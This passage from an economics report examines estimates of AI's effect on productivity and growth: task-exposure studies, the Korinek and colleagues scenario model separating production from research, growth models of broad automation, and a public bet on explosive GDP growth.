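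Claude's users are also unrepresentative of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) finds that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of use through business software, but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs and account for 0.7 percent of conversations. Yin and Ogut estimated the effect of exposure on employment several times with the same method, changing only the source of the usage data. The estimates varied by a factor of 1.9, and replacing consumer data from Claude with business data reversed the sign of the estimate. Reweighting the data to match the workforce shrank the estimated effects by 42 percent for Microsoft's Copilot and 93 percent for Claude.

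Yin and Ogut conclude that usage records are better evidence of how AI helps its users than of where it replaces workers. A company that has fully automated its customer service no longer has customer service workers whose conversations could appear in the data. This gap is serious for the production channel because the largest savings would come from full automation.

### Physical work and the age of the inputs

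All of these ratings cover what language models and related software could do, and they barely account for robots. Arnon puts exposure at 20 percent for transportation and moving goods, 14 percent for factory production, 9 percent for construction and 3 percent for cleaning and maintaining buildings. Much of the exposed work in such jobs is presumably paperwork. The OECD economists put exposure at 10 to 30 percent of tasks in farming, mining and construction. In 2024 they included one scenario in which AI combines with robotics, and the gains were larger, partly because manual industries then hold back the average less.

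So the formula, as economists have used it, covers only part of what Erdil and Barnett mean by broad automation, which limits the gains it can show. If AI took over every exposed task and eliminated its entire labor cost, the gain would be 0.20 × 0.535, or about 11 percent, with Acemoglu's affected share, and about 21 percent with Arnon's. Spread over a decade, that is one to two percentage points of extra growth a year, far from the tenfold acceleration that Erdil and Barnett consider possible. An argument for transformative growth through the production channel has to assume that machines will also do physical work, as well as office work that the raters of 2023 considered out of reach.

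The Eloundou ratings used in these estimates are out of date because they describe language models as of early 2023. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) has models rate the tasks again, using current evidence about AI and information about working conditions. Many tasks that once needed special software are now directly exposed, since AI agents can browse and operate digital tools themselves. But the new ratings put more tasks in the "not exposed" class than the GPT-4 ratings of 2023 did, because the models had to consider whether a job requires someone to be physically present. The old figures therefore understate what AI can do at a computer and may overstate what it can do elsewhere. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026) offers an index that others can re-estimate as AI changes. A model labels the tasks both with and without recent news about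 AI.

The estimates of labor savings are even more dated. They come from experiments with the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 and 2023, which helped a person work faster, whereas an agent that completes a task alone saves most of the labor. A rough calculation of the difference uses the more defensible inputs: Arnon's 40 percent share of affected work, Aghion and Bunel's estimates that automating half of that work is profitable and saves 40 percent of the labor, and Acemoglu's labor share. Together they imply a gain of 4.3 percent over ten years. If agents saved 90 percent of the labor instead, the gain would be 9.6 percent, or nearly a point a year. Both are well above Acemoglu's estimate, and the second is close to the gain from the computer boom.

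### Research counted as a cost, and the limit to small changes

This formula treats research like any other spending by firms. If AI cut the cost of all US research by 14.4 percent, Acemoglu's average saving, the gain under the formula would be 0.5 percent, because research makes up 3.5 percent of GDP.

But if companies and governments kept their research budgets unchanged, they would get 17 percent more research for the money. With an elasticity between 0.12 and 0.3, the range that past data support, output would eventually rise by 1.9 to 4.8 percent, or four to ten times as much. The formula omits this gain because it values an input at what firms pay for it today, which leaves out spillovers and later growth.

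Economists who use the formula acknowledge that it leaves out AI's effect on innovation. Aghion and Bunel call their estimate a lower bound for this reason. They expect AI's effect on the production of ideas to raise the growth rate permanently, but decline to estimate by how much. Arnon lists innovation among the things his projections omit, along with new products, new kinds of work and changes in quality. At the American Economic Association session, Baily and colleagues compared generative AI to the microscope, an invention that made other inventions easier. Bontadini and colleagues modeled innovation as a separate sector that supplies the rest of the economy, and estimated that AI could add as much as one percentage point a year to US labor productivity growth. A low task-based estimate is therefore evidence only about AI's effect through production. If the effect through research were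 large, a low task-based estimate would support the view that research agents will matter most.

Hulten's theorem is also accurate only for small changes, because a task's share of spending shifts as its price falls. If a task accounts for 10 percent of spending and its cost falls by 10 percent, the formula gives a gain of 1 percent. The true gain is between 1.0 and 1.1 percent under a wide range of assumptions about how easily firms can substitute one task for another. If the cost falls by 90 percent, the formula gives 9 percent. The true gain is about 10 percent if firms need the task in fixed proportion to everything else, but 90 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 2, because firms then redesign their work to use far more of the cheaper task. Acemoglu's cost savings are small enough for the theorem to hold. For agents that do a job at a tenth of its former cost, the gain depends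 mainly on how well cheap tasks can replace expensive ones, which the formula leaves out.

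## A scenario model that separates production from research

The task formula leaves out discovery and becomes unreliable when cost savings are large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix both problems. It simulates the US economy up to the start of 2030 and lets AI raise output through ordinary work and through a faster supply of new ideas. It reports the two effects separately, so the share of each is easy to calculate.

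The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. In all three of its scenarios, nearly all of AI's effect by 2030 comes from ordinary work rather than research, which Korinek and colleagues call surprising. An AI company has an interest in large forecasts, but this finding runs against the emphasis Anthropic's chief executive places on research. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which are meant to show what different assumptions about AI would imply.

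### Production: reach, adoption and gain per task

The model sorts workers into two groups. Management, professional, sales and office jobs employ 62.4 percent of them, and AI can affect any task in these "cognitive" occupations. It can't affect the tasks of builders, drivers, cooks and everyone else. For the affected work, the model uses Hulten's theorem with adoption as a separate term:

rise in TFP ≈ labor's share of income × affected share × diffusion × gain per task

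In the middle scenario, which Korinek and colleagues call "substantial", the calculation for 2030 runs as follows:

1. AI can do or assist 30 percent of the tasks that workers perform, weighted by pay.
2. Firms use it for 40 percent of that work, so AI takes part in 12 percent of all tasks.
3. On those tasks the gain is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. The same spending gets 57 percent more done, or equivalently the cost falls by 36 percent.
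4. Labor earns 60 percent of national income.

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

TFP ends up 2.9 percent higher. This figure is the same whether AI helps a worker or replaces one, because the cost of the task falls equally in both cases.

GDP rises by much more than 3 percent, and here replacement does matter. The number of workers is fixed, but firms can build more computers and machines. When a task passes from workers to capital, the economy can therefore expand it by investing. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does three quarters of its tasks alone in this scenario, and that one new task for people appears for every four it takes over. Their approximate solution for output per worker has four parts:

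- Cheaper tasks add 5.4 percent (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45).
- Moving tasks to capital, after subtracting the new human tasks, adds 6.8 percent.
- The tasks that people still do subtract 2.0 percent. The model's elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which means that cheap tasks are a poor replacement for expensive ones. The remaining human work becomes a weak link, a slow or costly part that limits the total.
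- Capital becomes scarcer and dearer as firms compete for it, which subtracts 1.5 percent.

The total is about 8.6 percent. In the full model, which also accounts for output lost to unemployment, GDP is 8.3 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger, and this extra capital accounts for more than half of the GDP gain.

These inputs are assumptions about 2030. Korinek and colleagues have firmer starting values for mid-2026, with an affected share of 14 percent and diffusion of 10 percent. But the 14 percent is Anthropic's observed exposure, which already reflects use, so multiplying it by diffusion partly counts adoption twice. This has little effect on the production gain in 2030, because they choose the 2030 values separately.

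The model's gain per task in 2026 comes from field trials and results from leading firms. It is about a quarter of Anthropic's earlier estimate from conversations with Claude, which was 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly a fivefold increase in productivity. The least optimistic scenario keeps the gain at 0.30 until 2030, and the most optimistic raises it to 0.80, half of Anthropic's estimate.

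### Research: a slightly larger budget each year

For research, the model has a stock of ideas that makes labor more productive at every task. The stock grows according to a version of the formula that Bloom and colleagues estimated:

growth rate of ideas = constant × research input ÷ ideas^2.86

The exponent is 2.86 instead of 3.1 because the units differ. Bloom and colleagues measured progress by its effect on TFP. Measuring it by its effect on labor multiplies the exponent by labor's share, 0.6, and gives 1.86. Bloom and colleagues also measured research by the number of researchers it could employ, while Korinek and colleagues measure it by the goods and services it uses. A fixed budget hires fewer people as wages rise, so this second change adds 1.

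A lasting 1 percent increase in research input eventually raises the stock of ideas by 0.35 percent (1 divided by 2.86). That raises TFP by 0.21 percent, in the middle of the 0.12 to 0.3 percent range that past data support. The model's assumptions about research in general are therefore not especially pessimistic.

AI has a small effect through research in this model because it increases research spending only by increasing GDP. The share of GDP that the country spends on research is 3.5 percent in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI. If AI raises GDP by 5 percent, research input also rises by 5 percent, and TFP growth rises from 1.00 to 1.05 percent a year. In the first year, AI therefore raises output by 5 percent through production, but raises TFP growth by only 0.05 percentage points through research.

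The research gain accumulates slowly. In the model's most optimistic scenario, research input in 2030 is about a third above its path without AI. If research input stayed that far above the path, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 percent larger, but by 2030 it is only 0.61 percent larger. At the model's settings, roughly half of any remaining gap closes every 14 or 15 years.

### The three scenarios in 2030

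The last row of the table is the rise in ideas multiplied by labor's share (0.6) and divided by the total rise in TFP. The other figures come from Korinek and colleagues.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per task (logarithmic) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
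| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Stock of ideas above the path without AI | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| Ideas' share of the TFP gain | about 6% | about 4% | about 3% |

In the extreme scenario, ideas contribute 0.6 × 0.61, or about 0.37 percentage points, to a TFP gain of 13.4 percent. Their share of the GDP gain is even lower, at about 2 percent, because automation also attracts so much new capital. Ideas' share is smallest in the scenario with the most AI because most of that scenario's gains arrive in its last two years, leaving almost no time for research to respond.

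The modest scenario comes close to Acemoglu's estimate of the rise in TFP, but reaches it in under half the time. The extreme one has no precedent. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, point out that growth reaches double digits in this scenario alone. They think 4 to 5 percent a year is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. That is nearly a bet against the extreme scenario. (Moll was also one of the economists who commented on a draft of the paper.)

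Moll and Imas include the automation of research among five conditions that would all have to hold for double-digit growth. The extreme scenario appears to reach double-digit growth without it, since growth in the stock of ideas rises only from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. But the scenario's growth rate is for an economy still in transition to AI. AI can affect at most the 62.4 percent of work that is cognitive, and firms can't use it for more than 100 percent of that work. As AI nears both limits, its spread adds less to growth, leaving only rising gains per task and new ideas as sources of growth.

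The transition would be very hard on some workers. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower in 2030 than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs is 33.6 percent higher. Overall unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is a third larger, so total labor income hardly changes. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, reran the model's code over ten years and found that workers as a group would need some compensation only in the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model has no robots, and assuming no progress in robotics for a decade is a strong assumption.

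In the model, the three scenarios diverge mostly after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*) that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising. Data on the stock of ideas would help much less to distinguish the scenarios, because that stock differs between them by about half a percent by 2030.

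### What Americans expect

To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. They then ran the answers through the model.

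The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result is a GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results runs from 3 to 19 percent.

The public may be overestimating how much work AI will be able to do. Survey respondents in cognitive jobs gave a median estimate of 27 percent for the share of their own working time AI could handle by 2030, but their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent. Using 27 percent instead would put the affected share of the economy's work near 17 percent, below even the modest scenario.

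About 39 percent of respondents think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent think it never will. The model counts this discovery as one of eight tasks, each of which adds about 7 percentage points to the affected share, so it has the same weight as monthly bookkeeping. The model therefore treats an expectation of Nobel-level science as an expectation of slightly more office automation. AI speeds up the arrival of new ideas in the model only by raising GDP.

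### Research agents hidden in the production channel

The same thing happens when AI improves AI, where it matters much more. Research agents at an AI company might produce a model that can do more tasks and do each one better. Korinek and colleagues choose the affected share and the gain per task for each scenario rather than simulating this process. They describe the gains from recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) as "hard-coded" into the gain per task, so any such gains count toward production.

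They could be a large part of the total. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the paper, the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI as well as fast adoption. A rough calculation gives an idea of what is at stake. Keep the extreme scenario's adoption, but lower the affected share and the gain per task to their values in the substantial scenario:

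0.6 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.049

The same formula gives 0.144 with the extreme scenario's values. If research agents at AI companies caused the whole difference in ability between the two scenarios, they would account for about two thirds of the extreme scenario's TFP gain.

This assumption is generous, because human researchers and bigger computers would deserve some of the credit, and a better model adds nothing through this formula until people use it in ordinary jobs. Even so, research's share of the same scenario can be well over half if the credit goes to the research that improved the AI, or 3 percent if it goes to the work the AI then did. The 3 percent covers only other kinds of discovery, such as new drugs, materials and industrial processes.

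### How much the research channel could be missing

Even for those discoveries, Korinek and colleagues think their estimate is probably a lower bound. In their model, new ideas never automate tasks or improve the machines that were already doing tasks before 2024. Leaving out improvements to those machines could matter if Jones and Tonetti are right that better capital produced most past TFP growth. The model also has a single stock of ideas that helps workers equally at all tasks, so research can't concentrate on the tasks that hold up the rest. Coey makes the same criticism of a related growth model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, arguing that the economic incentives to direct research at those bottlenecks would be intense.

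The model also assumes that research involves the same mix of work as the rest of the economy, including construction and cleaning, though real research is more cognitive. In the extreme scenario, AI does about 48 percent of cognitive tasks and cuts the cost of each by 55 percent. If research consisted entirely of cognitive tasks, a project would cost roughly 30 percent less. With a budget a third larger as well, research input in 2030 would be nearly twice its level without AI, instead of 1.3 times. But the stock of ideas would still be only about 1.5 percent larger, again because most of the increase in research input comes late.

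A bigger difference would require research agents to raise research input sharply and early. The following figures, calculated from the model's equation for ideas, illustrate by how much. They are not one of the paper's scenarios. They assume that research input jumps at the start, for whatever reason, and then stays at the same multiple of its old path.

| Time since the jump | Rise in ideas if research input doubles | Rise in ideas if it increases tenfold |
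|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7% | 45% |
| 10 years | 12% | 68% |
| 20 years | 18% | 93% |
| Long run | 27% | 124% |

Output per worker at first rises a little less than the stock of ideas because investment takes time to catch up. In the case of doubling, it rises by about 6 percent after five years and, like the stock of ideas, by 27 percent in the long run. If the research budget then grows with the larger economy, the long-run gain is about 45 percent.

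Doubling research input immediately would add almost as much output in five years as automating office work does in the substantial scenario. Research input would have to rise to about 2.3 times its normal level to match that scenario's 8.3 percent gain, and to nearly eight times to match the extreme scenario's 32.4 percent.

These multiples are probably too low, because the model assumes that researchers never duplicate one another's work. They would also be hard to reach, because research input includes laboratories, prototypes and clinical trials as well as thinking, and research agents would multiply only the thinking. Korinek and colleagues likewise attribute their small estimate to physical tasks that would continue to slow research down. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption of the model, and more than one of the economists who read the draft argued that they may be underestimating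 how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic lists this among the unresolved criticisms. Korinek also coauthored a 2026 model with Davidson and others in which automated research can make growth explode.

### What the model leaves out of production

The model's omissions bias its results in both directions. Leaving out robots removes the physical half of broad automation and keeps physical tasks expensive, which limits the value of everything AI does in offices. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a 2023 review revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek consider what would happen if machines could do essentially all work, including building more machines. They find that completely automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

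The supply of capital is uncertain too. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in what its owners can charge for its use. If that response is only 1 percent, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32 to 21 percent. If firms can get all the capital they want at the old price, the gain rises to 43 percent. The GDP gain therefore varies by 22 percentage points depending on this assumption, while the entire research channel contributes less than one point.

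The result depends even more on the date chosen. If AI stopped improving and spreading in 2030, but the extreme scenario's production gain and larger research budget continued, ideas would supply about a fifth of the total gain in TFP by 2045 and eventually about a third, even with no research agents in the calculation. The paper's result is good evidence that discoveries outside AI will add little to output by 2030 unless research input rises severalfold within the next year or two. It is much weaker evidence about their contribution in the 2040s.

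## Growth models of broad automation and its slowest tasks

The scenario model of Korinek and colleagues ends in 2030 and leaves out robots. Forecasts of 20 or 30 percent annual growth concern what could happen once machines can do nearly all work, including building more machines.

In today's economy, doubling the number of machines would raise output by only about 32 percent (2^0.4), because the same people would have to run them all. Each further machine adds less than the last, so investment alone can't keep output growing. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, this limit would disappear. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, and the extra output would pay for still more machines. The growth rate would then be:

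growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − yearly wear

Full automation removes the limit on growth, but how fast the economy then grows depends on how cheaply machines can replace people. Jones and Tonetti use round figures for the United States, which invests 20 percent of its output, has 40 cents of annual output for each dollar of capital, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. At those values, a fully automated economy would grow by only 3 percent a year (0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05). If a dollar's worth of AI and robots produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 15 percent. Investing 40 percent of output as well would raise growth to 35 percent.

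This calculation includes no new discoveries. Trammell and Korinek say that AI which replaces workers lets capital "self-replicate", while AI which produces knowledge lets it "self-improve". They conclude from their survey of growth models that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both.

### Why past automation didn't speed up growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts with a simple model in which the exponent on capital (0.4 above) is the share of work that machines do. In this model, long-run growth in output per worker equals TFP growth divided by the share of work left to people. If TFP grows 1 percent a year, output per worker grows 1.7 percent a year when machines do 40 percent of the work, 2.5 percent when they do 60 percent, and 10 percent when they do 90 percent.

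History doesn't fit this model. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, yet US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year, and capital's share of income was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One possible explanation is that people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and his coauthors explore another, the Baumol effect. Farms and factories became so productive that their prices fell, but customers didn't buy enough extra food and goods to offset the lower prices, so both sectors shrank as a share of GDP. Capital's overall share of income could therefore stay stable as machines took over more tasks, because the tasks already automated earned a shrinking share.

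In one version of their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and there is no other technical progress. Growth then settles at a steady rate, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

growth in output per person = fraction of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − σ)

If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person grows by 2 percent a year. Capital's share of income levels off at around a third, even as the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero. Workers crowd into the remaining tasks, so each task gets more labor. On this account, automation kept growth at 2 percent for a century, and growth speeds up only if automation does. Automating 3 percent of the remaining tasks each year would eventually raise growth to 6 percent.

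The same reasoning applies to research. If machines took over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, the effect would be like the research workforce growing 2 percentage points a year faster, provided laboratories could get enough equipment. With the exponent of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated, this would eventually add about 0.65 percentage points to TFP growth, or 1.1 points to growth in output per hour once firms had invested in response. At the same pace of automation, research would therefore add about half as much to growth as ordinary work. Matching the contribution of ordinary work would require automating research roughly twice as fast, which is possible because most research tasks don't involve lifting or driving.

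Aghion and colleagues conclude that weak links can prevent an explosion in ideas just as they can in goods. They also describe how AI could slow or even end growth if some steps in research still need people, by helping rivals take business from inventors so quickly that people stop bothering to invent.

### GATE and growth above 20 percent

The best-known quantified case for very fast growth from broad automation is GATE, a simulation that Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI released in 2025. In the model, investors pay for chips and better software, the added computing power lets AI do more kinds of tasks, the chips then run AI workers, and the extra output pays for the next round of investment. Tasks are complements, so the slowest ones limit total output. The model assumes that investment follows the best available plan, made with full knowledge of what AI will bring. It also takes as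 given how much computing power AI needs before it can do each task. Nobody has measured these requirements, and the dates in the simulation depend heavily on them.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the model produced fast growth, as expected, but earlier than expected. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of the tasks that people do. Growth above 30 percent a year, which the paper calls explosive, requires automating 50 to 70 percent of those tasks.

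### What happens when some tasks become free

How can 30 percent be enough if the other 70 percent hold everything back? The answer depends on how much the economy gains when a group of tasks costs nothing at all. If those tasks made up a share s of all spending, output is multiplied by:

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ is close to zero, firms need every task in nearly fixed proportions. If tasks that took 37 percent of spending become free, firms can spend their whole budget on the tasks that took the other 63 percent and buy about 1.6 times as much of each (1 ÷ 0.63). Output rises by the same factor. When σ is higher, firms can also substitute the free tasks for some of the costly ones, so output rises more.

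| Tasks that become free | Share of spending | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.5% | 1.04 times | 1.05 times | 1.07 times |
| All cognitive work | 37% | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Nine tenths of everything | 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |

The 37 percent figure is the share of US workers in cognitive occupations, 62.4 percent, multiplied by labor's 60 percent share of income. It is probably an underestimate, because those occupations pay more than average.

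The formula explains why Epoch AI can get such fast growth from partial automation. Thirty percent of labor tasks account for about 18 percent of spending, and making them free raises output by about 49 percent when σ is 0.5. The economy would grow by 22 percent a year if this took two years, and by about 4 percent a year if it took ten. So 20 percent growth at that stage requires extremely quick automation or a great deal of extra capital along the way.

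Broad automation has a far larger effect than research in this sum, which, like the task formula, leaves out what new ideas would add to output later. The eventual gain from a tenfold increase in research effort is 32 to 100 percent, many times the 4 to 7 percent in the table.

The formula also applies to research, where experiments and equipment are the likely weak links. For research to add as much output as automating office work does in the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, research input would have to rise to about 2.3 times its normal level. AI would have to eliminate the cost of tasks that make up 34 percent of research costs if σ is 0.5, or 57 percent if σ is close to zero. Matching the extreme scenario would take an eightfold rise in research input, which raises the required share to between 65 and 88 percent, depending on σ.

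Economists disagree about the value of σ, though most think it is below 1. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that a person can carry 100 million times as many transistors in a pocket as in the early 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so many more of them that this share would have risen. Published estimates for capital and labor as a whole average 0.3 in a survey that Jones and Tonetti cite, while newer studies give 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits and use 0.3, because substitution between capital and labor includes machines taking over human tasks and so should be easier than substitution between tasks.

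Their gains are also smaller than those in the table. In their example, infinite productivity at cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP raises output by only about 18 percent, because their formula leaves the freed workers and machines idle. If these could all move to the remaining tasks, the gain would be 78 percent. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, so the 18 percent figure is better for the short run and the 78 percent figure is better for a generation.

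### How much past growth depended on automation

Jones and Tonetti have also used this kind of model to reinterpret American growth since 1950. The March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper gives the following account of private business:

1. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023.
2. ChatGPT listed the essential tasks of each sector and judged which of them machines were doing in each decade. By its answers, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.
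3. With σ at 0.3, that pace explains all the measured growth in the productivity of labor. Improvement in people's own skill at each task, plus everything else that raises TFP, comes to roughly zero (at most −0.1 percent a year).
4. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Capital's share of income averaged 0.35, and 0.35 × 3.6 is about 1.3 points, which covers the whole of TFP growth.

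In this account, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing from the switch at first. The gain comes over the following decades because the machine keeps improving, while the worker would not have.

Jones and Tonetti used their model to test how much growth depended on automating new tasks. They let machines improve as fast as they really did, but restricted them to the tasks machines were already doing in 1950. At least 87 percent of TFP growth disappeared, because the slow tasks still done by people limited growth. The tasks done by machines became so cheap that capital's share of income was close to zero by 2023, when the actual share was 42 percent. When they froze automation in 1987 instead, the loss was 57 percent of TFP growth in car manufacturing, 50 percent in retail and in software, and 20 percent in computer manufacturing.

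These numbers depend heavily on σ. The loss from freezing automation in 1950 is 57 percent of TFP growth if σ is 0.1, and more than all of it if σ is 0.5. A bigger problem is the reliance on ChatGPT for estimates of economic history, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated lead over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the argument no longer holds. The January version of the paper, which put the lead at 5 points or more, called the ChatGPT estimates the weak link in the results.

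The growth needed both automation and research, so it would also be wrong to read the 87 percent as broad automation's share, with 13 percent left for research. In the growth model that Jones and Tonetti build on this history, machines improve because of new ideas. If research had stopped in 1950, firms could have kept installing 1950 machines in more jobs, but most of the growth would have disappeared in that case too.

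### The projected path

The growth model uses this history to make a forecast. Research receives a fixed share of output, and ideas follow nearly the same formula that Bloom and colleagues estimated, with an exponent of 3. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger output funds more research. Goods and ideas come from the same mix of tasks, so automating the production of one also automates the production of the other, and the model can't isolate the effect of research agents.

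Jones and Tonetti run the model with two assumptions about machines. In one, machines everywhere keep their past 3.6-point lead over people. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", they improve as quickly as in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points. The results have changed between versions.

| Version | Past pace: output per person above trend in 2040 | The same in 2060 | Computer pace: growth in 2040 | Computer pace: output per person in 2040 |
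|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | not included | not included |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% a year | 2.4 times trend |
| May 2026 (Jones's slides) | 4% | 15% | 13.0% a year | 3.2 times trend |

If machines keep improving at their past pace, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.3 percent in 2040 and 3 percent in 2080. If all machines improve as fast as computers, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. The simulation of this second case starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent, which did not happen in the real economy, so it is safer to read "2040" as twenty years after all machines begin to improve like computers.

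Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly a rise in output feeds back on itself. At the past pace, each extra 1 percent of output funds research that eventually adds a further 0.95 percent. Because that is below 1, the feedback fades and growth levels off, though at 19 percent a year and only after well over a century. At the computer pace, the figure is 2.06 and growth explodes. The long-run forecast is very sensitive to this figure. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 would cut the eventual growth rate from 19 to 9 percent, and nobody can measure the economy that precisely. The near-term forecast is much more robust. At the past pace, Jones and Tonetti get almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, although in the second case growth finally falls to half a percent a year.

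In November the National Bureau of Economic Research published the newest edition, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) quotes an example from it in which a tenfold productivity gain at tasks worth 1 percent of GDP raises output by less than 1 percent, but a tenfold loss at the same tasks cuts output by 68 percent on impact. The 68 percent figure matches a σ of 0.2, down from 0.3 in March, and at that value the gain is only about a quarter of a percent. The figure also assumes that nobody finds a workaround. Still, the asymmetry matters for an economy that depends on AI, because a failure or a cyberattack could do more damage than the automation did good. Jones makes the same point about someone using a system with superhuman programming ability to attack banks or a virology laboratory.

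Despite weak links, Jones expects AI to change more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and says that growth could explode, "but slowly". In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of one of Jones's articles, 冷眸 (2026) reports that he took leave from Stanford at the end of June 2026 to work for Anthropic, whose chief executive expects much faster growth than he does.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

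AI industry forecasts, several of which Moll and Imas collect, are far above all of these growth rates except the one in the computer-pace case. Amodei has said that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the remark. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, which may be uncharitable, since two doublings in a decade would need only 15 percent a year.

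They suggest asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, while at the usual 2 percent it takes 35 years. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. They suspect that most people would choose a lower growth rate after thinking about it this way.

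Moll and Imas accept that the theory allows double-digit growth. They show that a textbook growth model produces it with innocent-looking inputs once machines replace labor, and they describe themselves as extremely bullish about what AI will be able to do. Their objection is that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years needs five things to be true together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
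2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. Little of their money moves to messy jobs, to services they want from another person, or to scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

The first condition is mainly about time, and the two camps have the most to argue about there. The second condition involves weak links. When something becomes cheap, it tends to take a smaller share of spending, as computers did, and its further progress then counts for less in GDP. The fifth condition doesn't seem strictly necessary. By the formula at the start of this section, an economy of cheap enough self-building machines could grow by 15 percent a year with no new discoveries, but making the machines that cheap in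 the first place probably takes research.

Moll and Imas don't offer their baseline growth rate of 4 to 5 percent as a forecast. It is more than double the historical rate and well above what Jones and Tonetti get at the past pace of automation.

Moll, though not Imas, has bet his own money on the argument. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the earlier peak keeps a rebound from a recession from counting, and only humans count as persons. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. By November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet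 and Growth Outlook* (2026), Moll's side of his wager had grown to $80,000 against $20,000, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill, and the economist Robin Hanson had joined Moll.

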